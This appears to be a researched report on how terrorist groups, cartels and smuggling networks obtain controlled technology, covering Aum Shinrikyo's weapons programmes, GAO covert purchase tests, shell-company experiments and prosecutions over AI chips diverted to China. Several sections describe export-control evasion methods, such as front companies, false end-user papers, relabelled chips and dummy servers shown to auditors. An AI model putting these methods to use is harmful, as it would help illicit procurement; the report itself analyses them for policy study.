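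In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated why the cult's chemical programme went so much further than its biological one. They interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned these people in detail about biological weapons, because those weapons had hurt nobody. The interviews took place about 15 years after the events, and prisoners have their own motives for what they say. Japan executed Asahara and twelve followers in 2018, so researchers can no longer question them.

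Danzig argued that a trained chemist can work largely from written instructions, while biology requires more tacit knowledge. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying at the study's launch, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The head of Aum's biological programme had studied viruses, not bacteria.

Fear of discovery also hurt the programme. Aum could have tried to order bacteria from the collections that supply laboratories, but its leaders apparently worried that the police would trace the order after an attack. This fear seems to have hindered them more than any refusal of a licence. They turned to theft and to a sympathiser instead, and probably never obtained a harmful strain.

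Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in START's study of Aum, put more of the blame on the cult itself. They describe unchecked fantasy, ideological limits and capricious leadership. Members discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, and several went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine. The cult also sprayed a supposed toxin around Tokyo even though tests on mice had shown that it had no effect.

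The Japanese police were slow, but they disrupted the programme without knowing it existed. In 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, and did not revive the biological work until 1992. In 1993 police collected samples after neighbours complained of a foul smell from an Aum building, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

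### Groups that built simpler things

FARC, the Colombian guerrilla army, had the more practical goal of moving cocaine past patrols that kept getting better at finding speedboats. Jacome (2016) describes how it repeatedly redesigned its vessels over two decades, ending with reusable ones that travel entirely under water. Small Wars Journal describes how FARC also relied on a network of specialist builders, some of whom kidnapped naval engineers and forced them to help.

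Colombian forces found one such submarine in February 2011. The World's *Smuggling drugs in submarines* (2011) reported that it had room for eight tons of cocaine and had cost around $4 million. A Small Wars Journal article on what seems to be the same vessel put the cost at $2 million and the value of a full load at $150–200 million. Even at the higher cost and the lower load value, one successful trip would pay for 37 submarines, leaving aside the cost of the cocaine. A chip smuggler with a 30% markup would lose money if a quarter of the goods never arrived, but traffickers with margins like these could lose many vessels and keep improving the design.

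The Zetas, a Mexican drug cartel, built their radio network from equipment anyone could buy. Vice's *The CTO for Mexico's Bloodiest Cartel Built a Shadow Network* identifies its builder as José Luis Del Toro Estrada, who had a shop in McAllen, Texas, that sold walkie-talkies and serviced car alarms. American agents raided the shop in 2008. Halverson (2016), in *Los Zetas and Proprietary Radio Network Development*, found that the network lasted six years, until 2011, about three years after it lost its designer. It may have survived because the work was already divided among many people. According to Reason's *Illicit Communications Networks Connect Criminals Worldwide*, each regional boss bought and maintained the equipment for his own area.

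Assessments of Hamas's tunnels have changed over time. In 2016 START judged that the tunnels had achieved only limited success as an offensive weapon, though they frightened Israelis. Morag (2025), in *Subterranean Warfare's Strategic Coming of Age*, found that virtually all of Hamas's strategic assets were underground in the war that began in October 2023, and that the tunnels had strategic effects for both sides.

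Export controls have little bearing on any of these projects, which used ordinary materials and equipment. The builders could also test their work by checking whether a hull leaked or whether a radio reached the next town or needed another mast, while Aum's biologists had trouble telling whether they had made anything at all.

### Why groups try, and which ones succeed

Ackerman's comparison covers groups' decisions to attempt complex engineering, how they carried it out and the outcome. According to START's summary, a group is most likely to make the attempt when its circumstances have changed, its existing technology is inadequate, and it cannot get what it needs from outside. These conditions arguably drove the Provisional IRA, FARC and the Zetas. If so, cutting off a group's suppliers may sometimes push it to build its own technology, although what it builds will often be worse than what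 it wanted to buy.

Aum fits this pattern badly because no patrol or rival had made its old methods useless. Its leaders wanted to bring about the end of the world, and an election defeat seems to have convinced them to try.

The comparison suggests that five traits favour successful execution: a taste for risk, a willingness to commit large resources for a long time, a specialised research unit in a fairly safe place, persistence after setbacks, and access to expertise. Aum had most of them. It took extreme risks, had plenty of money, and ran its laboratories on its own land under laws that made the police wary of acting against religious groups. It kept trying after repeated failures, though Bleek found that it had a short attention span for individual projects. Its only obvious gap was in bacteriological expertise. The five traits therefore do not explain well why Aum failed at so much,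 unless one also considers the difficulty of the technology or the quality of the leaders' judgement.

Ackerman rightly presents these findings as hypotheses for later research to confirm. Five traits that a group either has or lacks can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. The researchers also knew how each case had ended before they looked for explanations, which makes it easy to see persistence in the groups that succeeded.

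### Do non-state buyers fail at the hardest technologies?

The six cases suggest that non-state groups can manage boats, radios and tunnels but fail at nuclear and biological weapons, with mixed results for chemical weapons. Khan's network got furthest with nuclear technology, and it had the support of a state laboratory. But only one of the groups, Aum, tried to build such weapons for its own use. Aum differed from FARC both in the technology it chose and in how its leaders thought, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains their results.

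Other cases also offer little evidence about biological weapons. When Bleek was writing, the only other known non-state attempt to make them and spread them through the air was the mailing of anthrax letters to American media and politicians in 2001. The letters killed five people, and the FBI attributed them to a scientist at a US Army laboratory. If the FBI was right, the person behind the successful attack got the skills and materials for it from a government.

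A few badly managed failures prove little about what a competent group could do. If such groups had a 50% chance of success, two failures in a row would occur a quarter of the time. Researchers would need 29 independent failures and no successes to rule out a success rate of 10% or more with the usual 95% confidence. Aum's nine failed attacks were not independent, because the same people made the same kinds of mistake, probably with the same useless material.

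Bleek called Aum's biological failure overdetermined, meaning that if one obstacle had not stopped the cult, another would have. Management matters a great deal when a project faces several obstacles. If there are four, a careless group with a 50% chance of getting past each will succeed 6% of the time, while a careful group with an 80% chance at each will succeed 41% of the time. In a line that CNAS (2011) quotes, Danzig and his co-authors compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

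On the other hand, Aum's bad management may have been a product of the kind of group it was. Willingness to kill thousands of people on a leader's orders probably goes together with poor judgement and an unwillingness to tell the leader that an experiment has failed. Aum also enjoyed wealth and police inattention that few later groups, even better-run ones, could count on. Its record is a poor guide to how a lawful company would do with smuggled equipment, since such a company can hire engineers openly and test what it has bought.

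The record since 1995 partly supports the sceptics. After the subway attack, several senior American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looked back roughly 25 years later, when no attack on the predicted scale had happened. This record is better evidence than Aum alone because it covers every group that might have tried. But nobody knows how many did try, and the groups that lost interest provide no evidence of how difficult such an attack would be.

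Chemical weapons are the exception to any general rule that such groups fail. Aum made and used them, and so did Islamic State, in Iraq and Syria. Lucey (2021) compared the two groups in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* and judged the threat from such groups to be enduring.

Early failures may also be a stage that groups pass through. Valens Global's *VNSAs as Deadly Early Adopters* (2021) describes an adoption curve in which a violent group's success rate with a new technology improves markedly at a "breakthrough" stage, after which companies and governments develop countermeasures. FARC's submarines fit this curve closely. Aum's sarin programme fits it partly, since the cult treated Matsumoto as a test run for larger attacks. The cult's biological programme had not reached a breakthrough when the arrests of 1995 ended it, and whether it would have is unknown.

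## Covert purchases and field experiments

Police and court files mostly record buyers who got caught. In a covert test, investigators pose as the buyer and place every order themselves, so they can count the orders that nobody questioned as well as those that someone stopped.

### Shopping with a rented mailbox

Between May 2008 and June 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, used a shell company to try to buy goods that terrorists and foreign governments were known to want. They incorporated the company, built it a website, rented mailboxes in the United States and invented its staff. *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to a House subcommittee, describes what they obtained.

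The testimony covers 12 cases, seven involving dual-use goods and five involving military ones. The investigators bought ten items for about $14,300 in total and borrowed an eleventh. They got a price quote for the twelfth, an oscilloscope costing over $7,500, but did not buy it. The seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through.

| Item | Price | What the seller asked for or checked |
|---|---|---|
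| Triggered spark gap, a medical switch that can also detonate a nuclear weapon | $735 | A form with the buyer's name and intended use |
| Accelerometer suitable for "smart" bombs | $2,766 | A promise not to export it |
| Gyro chip, used to steer missiles and aircraft | $3,146 | An end-user agreement |
| Ten military-grade data receivers | $248 | Nothing beyond payment |
| Military body-armour vest | $2,417 | A military ID, which the investigators had forged, and whether the credit card was valid |
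| Night-vision monocular | $3,600 | A signed reseller agreement |
| Used engine computer from an F-16 fighter | $570 | A driving licence, an end-user agreement and a public-records search |
| Two encrypted military radios | Free loan | A driving licence |

Most of this paperwork only recorded what the buyer claimed. The F-16 seller did run a records search, but it was on a fictitious person and turned up nothing suspicious. The radio supplier offered the undercover investigator a job. The night-vision dealer limited sales to soldiers and police, but the bogus company got around this restriction by being accepted as a distributor.

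American law controlled exports of these goods, but sellers could supply them to a domestic customer without checking who the customer was, unless they knew or had reason to know that the customer planned to export them. Representative Bart Stupak called this "an enormous loophole in the law", according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls*.

The investigators also tested whether they could ship such items abroad undetected. They mailed non-working copies of several items, including the accelerometer and the gyro chip, to a country known for transshipment, using false shipping documents. Foreign police who knew about the test confirmed that the boxes arrived unopened. American officials were not surprised, and told GAO that they could not search every parcel leaving the country. Kutz concluded that illegal exports should be stopped at the original sale.

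Kutz reports no refusals and does not say how many sellers the investigators approached, so the results do not give a success rate. Even if the investigators had picked 11 sellers at random and all 11 had sold to them, sellers could still be catching as many as 24% of such orders, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a buyer who needed ten items would have a 6% chance of getting them all unnoticed. The test is therefore much better evidence about a customer who needs one spark gap than about a weapons programme that has to keep buying for years.

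### Later GAO tests

In a test published in 2017, GAO invented a federal agency and applied to a Pentagon programme that passes surplus equipment to law enforcement. It obtained more than 100 controlled items, worth an estimated $1.2 million. The investigators won approval entirely by email, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon fixing problems that let fake federal agency get $1.2 million*. The Pentagon agency that runs the programme responded by drawing up formal agreements with participating agencies and asking applicants for more information.

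GAO has tested controls on the sale of radioactive material several times, which gives a rough idea of whether they improve after a failure. Hospitals and industry use such material, but terrorists could spread it with a "dirty bomb". GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes the earlier tests. In 2007, investigators obtained a genuine licence for a shell company, altered it, and got sellers to agree to supply a dangerous quantity. In 2016 they did the same, though only one of their three shell companies got a licence.

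For the 2022 test, GAO investigators forged licences. Two sellers shipped material that could permanently injure someone who handled it for several hours, and the investigators refused the parcels on delivery. Stricter checks apply to larger quantities, but a buyer might reach such a quantity by combining orders from several sellers. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake, according to the *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the material. GAO's summary mentions only the two successful purchases.

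GAO asked the NRC to immediately require sellers to check these licences with the regulator. The NRC staff drafted a rule, but in March 2024 the commissioners could not reach a decision on it, and by March 2026 GAO had seen no further action. The NRC is also working on licences that are harder to forge and expects to finish in early 2027, about 20 years after GAO first altered a licence.

### Global Shell Games

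GAO easily set up its front company because the owners were real officials in their own country. A broker who wants an untraceable company needs someone to form it without asking for identification, which international rules forbid. FATF requires that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company, and in practice this usually depends on the firm that formed it having checked the customer's identity.

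The political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether such firms obey the rule. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms and business lawyers in 182 countries, using the names of 21 fictitious consultants. Each consultant wanted to form a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep things confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm would need.

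The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In others, he worked in government procurement in a very corrupt country, or for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia while holding the passport of a country that firms might associate with terrorism. Some versions mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and one offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

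Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification, and about 26% asked for some but not the certified copy that the researchers counted as full compliance. The study's headline figure, that 48% of replies failed to ask for proper identification, combines these two groups. About half of the other 52% refused the business, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the rules. Only about a quarter of all replies asked for certified documents.

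The researchers also calculated the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get one offer of an anonymous company, which they called the "Dodgy Shopping Count". The last column below shows how many emails would give a 90% chance of at least one offer, if the firms decide independently.

| Location of firm | Average emails per anonymous offer | Share of emails that got such an offer | Emails for a 90% chance |
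|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 7.8 | 13% | 17 |
| Developing countries | 12 | 8% | 27 |
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4% | 57 |

Firms in tax havens were the strictest, despite the havens' reputation for secrecy. Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas ranked near the top, while Britain, Australia, Canada and the United States ranked near the bottom. Findley and colleagues argue that rich countries must be unwilling to enforce the rule, since poorer ones manage to. In a separate American sample, 77% of emails got no answer, but 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample.

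Firms took little notice of warning signs. The corrupt-looking official had to send about as many emails as the Norwegian (11.3 against 11.5). The apparent terrorist financier had to send more, 18.5, mainly because fewer firms replied. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, but American firms became more careful when the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority.

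The study's claim that many firms can be bribed is weaker. When the customer offered extra money, many firms evidently stopped answering. The share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 19% to 14%, but the share that led to an anonymous offer also fell, from 8.7% to 6%, although that second drop could be chance.

All these figures are hard to interpret, mainly because a firm that ignores a suspicious email may be quietly obeying the rules. The researchers wrote again to the firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% ignored that email too. Most of the firms' silence therefore probably had nothing to do with risk, although a firm that already distrusted unsolicited foreign emails might have ignored this one for the same reason.

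Even the tax-haven figure is low for a procurement network, which needs only one willing firm and can send a few dozen emails at almost no cost. A competent broker also does not write like the fictitious terrorist financier. Li Fangwei's front companies, for example, presumably looked like ordinary metals traders to a formation agent.

### New ownership rules

Governments tightened the rules considerably in the following decade. Britain and the European Union set up registers of companies' real owners, and the United States passed its Corporate Transparency Act in 2021. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) repeated their experiment with about 5,400 emails in 2020 and 2021 and found no improvement. The share of emails that led to an anonymous offer rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7%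 to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small rise in anonymous offers may not reflect a real change.

One reason may be that the registers did not check entries. The British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The experiment could not have detected much benefit from registers anyway, because it measured whether firms asked for documents. Findley and colleagues also compared countries' laws in 2010 with the behaviour of their firms in the first experiment. Countries with stricter laws had more compliant firms, a relationship the researchers call relatively strong. But the laws accounted for only 17% of the variation between countries, and US firms were far less compliant than expected from US laws.

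In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners under the 2021 act. That November, Britain began phasing in compulsory identity checks for directors and controlling owners. Both changes came after the second experiment, so its figures may be out of date for these two countries.

### Banks

An anonymous company is of little use for buying from abroad without a bank account. For their next experiment, the researchers formed a dozen real companies around the world and sent more than 15,000 emails asking some 5,000 banks for accounts. They varied how risky the company looked and how much revenue it claimed. Banks are supposed to check riskier customers more carefully, and one might expect them to favor companies with more revenue.

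Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and that the money on offer made no difference. In describing their data set, Findley and colleagues are slightly more favourable, calling banks "moderately responsive to risk" but the effects small. They suggest that banks follow routines rather than weigh each customer. FATF officials have complained of the same "tick-box" habit.

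If the findings are right, a network gains little by offering a bank more business, and a bank may not notice a problem with a customer whose forms are in order. But the experiment tested only how banks answered first enquiries. A bank's monitoring or a correspondent bank in New York might still catch a company over months of payments.

### The ethics of deception

All these tests involved lying to people who had not agreed to take part. Findley and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board for the shell-company study, and argued that no honest method would work, since firms that break a rule are unlikely to admit it when asked. They bought no companies, because signing the papers in a false name would have been a crime, and they destroyed the records that identified individual firms. They estimated that each reply took three to five minutes, or 140–230 hours in total for the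 roughly 2,800 replies in the first round. That burden seems modest given what the study found.

In defence of the bank experiment, they added that researchers should be willing to "study up", meaning to investigate rich and powerful institutions. This argument applies better to an international bank than to a one-person formation agency. The experiment could also harm people outside the study, because a firm that hears about it may become more suspicious of a real Lebanese consultant who has done nothing wrong.

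GAO told the sellers afterwards what it had done, and as a result a supplier stopped at least one of them from selling a product. That distributor had sold the investigators infrared flag patches, which help American soldiers recognise each other at night, without asking for the military ID that the supplier required. GAO also abandoned part of its 2022 investigation, an attempt to import radioactive material, because of safety and security concerns.

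### From an open door to a working programme

GAO's purchases show that particular sellers would supply a fake customer. Findley and colleagues' experiments estimate how many firms would do so and what affects that decision. Neither method measures how many smugglers buy from such firms. For example, a test could find that one company-formation firm in ten will sell an anonymous company, whether smugglers are buying thousands of them or hardly any.

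The testers also differ from real smugglers. GAO's investigators did not risk prison and could stop after one item, but a smuggler may have a genuine business, years of contacts and a supplier who prefers not to ask questions. None of the testers went on to make anything with the goods, the stage at which Libya's centrifuge programme stalled.

None of these tests covered AI chip resellers, cloud providers or sellers of AI accounts. The shell-company results are probably the most applicable, since someone also has to form the front companies used in AI chip cases. GAO's purchases are a worse guide because a server full of AI chips costs far more than a $3,600 monocular, so the seller has more reason to investigate the customer but also more to lose by refusing the order. Cloud providers can also monitor what a customer does after the sale, which the maker of a spark gap cannot do. A randomised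 test could measure how often chip resellers ask who the end user is, and whether they ask more often when the order looks suspicious.

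## Court records: how AI chips have been diverted to China

Without covert tests, most evidence about AI chip sellers' checks comes from prosecutions. An indictment or criminal complaint contains only prosecutors' allegations. A guilty plea is an admission in court and counts as a conviction, even before sentencing.

### From chip designer to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Nvidia sells mainly to server makers, such as Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) in California, which build the chips into servers. A server maker may sell directly to a data-centre operator, or through a distributor and then a reseller. The operator can use the servers itself or rent out time on them, so the firm whose work runs on the chips may be five sales away from Nvidia.

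A US licensing officer sees a sale of AI servers only if the declared destination requires a licence. In March 2026, exporters could ship Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without one, according to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*. If the paperwork names a buyer in one of those countries, the seller's own compliance staff have to work out who will really use the servers.

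Nvidia in turn relies on its customers. Its spokesperson told The Business Times, in *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, that the company sells mostly to well-known partners, including server makers, who help it ensure that sales comply with US rules. Each firm in the chain knows its own customer best and has to take that customer's word about the next buyer. Each also earns money when its checks find nothing wrong, because the sale can go ahead. Sales staff know what questions their compliance colleagues will ask, and the alleged organisers in the largest prosecution so far worked in sales.

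### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro who ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged scheme, without naming Supermicro:

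1. Brokers found customers in China.
2. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
3. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records so that Supermicro would approve the orders.
4. Supermicro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
5. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

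Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department's announcement alleges that at least $510 million worth of servers, equal to about a fifth of those purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no diversion figure for the rest of the two years, though press reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled. The network seems to have been rushing to get ahead of a planned American rule, announced in January 2025, that would have required licences for chip shipments to Southeast Asia from the middle of May. According to Business Standard, Liaw allegedly sent one of Company-1's executives a message that month, urging that they hurry to beat the 13 May deadline. The Trump administration later scrapped the rule, so its main effect on this network may have been to speed up its work.

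Supermicro audited its customer in August 2025, a few months after the alleged spring shipments. According to prosecutors, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of Supermicro's products. They allegedly reused some of the dummies when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer.

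Supermicro's auditors knew what they were looking for, unlike the Malaysian experts who failed to identify centrifuge parts in photographs. But the auditors apparently judged the servers by appearance and serial number. They would probably have discovered the dummy servers if they had switched on a few machines chosen at random.

The size of the orders was another warning sign. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that the alleged front company provided 5% of what Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025. A customer that large needs buildings, electricity and engineers, all of which are hard to fake. Someone quoted by Fortune (2026) called the scheme "pretty sophisticated" and said that Supermicro's compliance function had apparently not detected it. The compliance function may deserve more blame than this suggests, although a member of Supermicro's board was allegedly among those deceiving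 it.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It says the alleged conduct broke its policies. It also says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Singapore is also investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Its government complained in November that Supermicro had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. The company said it had been responsive.

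Prosecutors have not named the buyers. Tom's Hardware reports in *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* that Company-1 was based in Thailand and that the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

The three defendants are at different stages:

- **Sun** first pleaded not guilty, then on 8 October 2026 admitted four counts: conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice.
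- **Liaw** has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to open on 2 November 2026. In June, however, his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence, and the trial moved to March 2027, as Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reports.
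- **Chang** has not appeared in court, and prosecutors call him a fugitive.

Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that servers went to China illegally, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. The judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, six months after Liaw's trial is expected to begin. American courts often wait until after a related trial to sentence a defendant who has agreed to testify, though the terms of Sun's deal are not public.

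### Other American cases

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. They falsely described the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in funding came by wire transfer from China. Prosecutors announced the plea on 8 December 2025. CyberScoop pointed out the contrast with President Trump's statement the same day that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

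The investigation, called Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against two other men. One of them, Fanyue Gong, owned a technology company in New York. According to the complaint against him, straw purchasers obtained Nvidia chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

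Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. He allegedly found people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics firm in Hong Kong and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After the authorities detained a shipment, he allegedly helped devise a story to get it released. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked 'Operation Gatekeeper' broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*, different companies in different countries handled the buying, disguising and shipping, much as in Khan's network.

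The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. If all of it had come from Hsu's trade, the loss would have been about 31% of the $160 million. The break-even loss for markups of 30–50% is 23–33%, so a seizure of this size could have wiped out most or all of the profit. But the seizures covered the whole operation, including Gong's and Yuan's part, and whoever sent money from China in advance may have borne much of the loss.

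Some of the other cases involved ordinary people. Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang ran ALX Solutions, founded shortly after the October 2022 controls. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* reports that it sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, while the payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong. American officials could not find the supposed Singapore recipient of one $28.4 million shipment. In the Janford Realtor case, prosecutors indicted four men in November 2025 over exports to China and Hong Kong. The Yeshiva World's *Feds Charge Four in Nvidia Chip Export Plot to China, Hong Kong* reports that an American AI cloud company had just named one of them chief technology officer and then withdrew the offer.

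The US Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* describes an alleged attempt to buy servers from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The Washington Times (2026) dates the start of that plan to about May 2023, nearly three years before the charges. In the most recent American case, from around the start of October 2026, the head of Earthmade Computer in California allegedly sent AI servers worth about $300 million to China.

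### An Nvidia manager on trial in Taiwan

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a group that included a senior manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch and two Supermicro employees. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Neither Nvidia nor Supermicro has been accused.

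*涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a report on a November hearing by the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gives the prosecution's account. A local company, Feihu Technology, ordered 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. On 10 September 2025, Nvidia and Supermicro sent staff to the data centre where Feihu said it would install them. Feihu had passed off a price quotation from the data centre as a lease, and the space could not have supported 130 such servers. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager, Chang Teng-lung, knew this, hid it from Nvidia's inspectors, and pressed Nvidia to approve the deal before they had finished. They also accuse him of concealing that Feihu was short of funds and that the money came from mainland Chinese companies.

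Feihu had received only two servers when its original buyer turned out to be unable to pay. An executive at another company then allegedly introduced Feihu to two customers in mainland China. 74 servers went to China through Japan and Indonesia. The remaining 56 were on their way to Japan when Taiwanese customs asked for an export licence for strategic goods. A member of the group allegedly forged the application but made a mistake that exposed the scheme.

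Two companies had visited the site and found nothing, because the person best placed to inform one of them was allegedly part of the scheme. A government licence requirement stopped the last consignment because it involved an official the group did not control. By then, more than half the servers were already gone.

Prosecutors say the defendants wanted "exorbitant profits". The group lost 43% of its 130 servers, so it would have needed a 76% markup on the 74 that arrived just to recover the cost of all 130.

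The charges are forgery and breach of trust, which means betraying an employer's interests. Chang could get up to five years in prison. A project manager at the data centre has denied any crime, comparing the company to a landlord whose tenants often move their servers. Prosecutors outside the United States often have to use charges like these because American export rules are not part of their law. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and it prosecutes chip cases as fraud. Malaysia had no suitable charge for the factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts.

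The table lists the American and Taiwanese cases. Except where somebody has pleaded guilty, the routes and sums are allegations.

| Case | Roles | Route to China | Sum or quantity | Chips | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Co-founder, sales manager, outside broker | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | B200, H200 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang a fugitive |
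| Hao Global | Texas exporter and his company | From the US, with false papers | At least $160 million, including attempts | H100, H200 | Both pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Gong and Yuan | Warehouse organiser; head of a Chinese firm's US subsidiary | US warehouses, some goods via Hong Kong | No separate figure | Nvidia GPUs | Charged, late 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | Four men, one a technology executive | China and Hong Kong | Millions of dollars | Nvidia AI chips | Indicted, November 2025 |
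| ALX Solutions | Two company operators | Singapore and Malaysia | Millions; one shipment of $28.4 million | H100 | Charged, August 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Would-be buyers | Thailand | Millions sought | Controlled chips in servers | Charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Company head | Direct or indirect route not established | About $300 million | Nvidia AI servers | Charged, autumn 2026 |
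| Feihu (Taiwan) | Nvidia manager, Supermicro staff, local firms | Japan and Indonesia | 74 servers shipped, 56 seized | B300 | Indicted, August 2026; hearings under way |

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing firm in Singapore, is the company with the largest sums under suspicion, but it has not been charged with anything. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to the research group C4ADS (2026).

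Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) describes the company records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its only shareholder is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and both list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments in 2024, so it must have acquired most of its new assets without paying cash that year, perhaps on credit or under leases. Identifying whoever provided any credit would do more to establish who controls the hardware than the names of the two officers do. C4ADS thinks the ultimate owners may have ties to China.

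The register also doesn't reliably show who ran the company. It shows that Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, stopped being managing director in November 2023. But Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports she was chief executive when American officials interviewed her in June 2025.

Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped Chinese companies either by sending servers on to China, which would be diversion, or by letting them use servers in Southeast Asia remotely, which US rules did not clearly restrict until November 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that when American inspectors visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024, they found servers that were supposed to be running still sealed in crates. The servers could have been awaiting shipment to China or waiting for a data centre to get power. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025,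 the month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records.

Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had made false declarations about the servers. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that they gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and that Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the inquiry began. Press reports have raised suspicions that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, but no investigation has established this, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

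The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Blacklisting requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Megaspeed did not respond when Reuters asked for comment that month.

### Universities and the armed forces as buyers

Court files contain little information about who uses the chips in China, but Chinese procurement records identify some buyers. C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. That is enough for seven servers of the common eight-chip type. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the chips were often hidden in large orders covering many products and suppliers.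 C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

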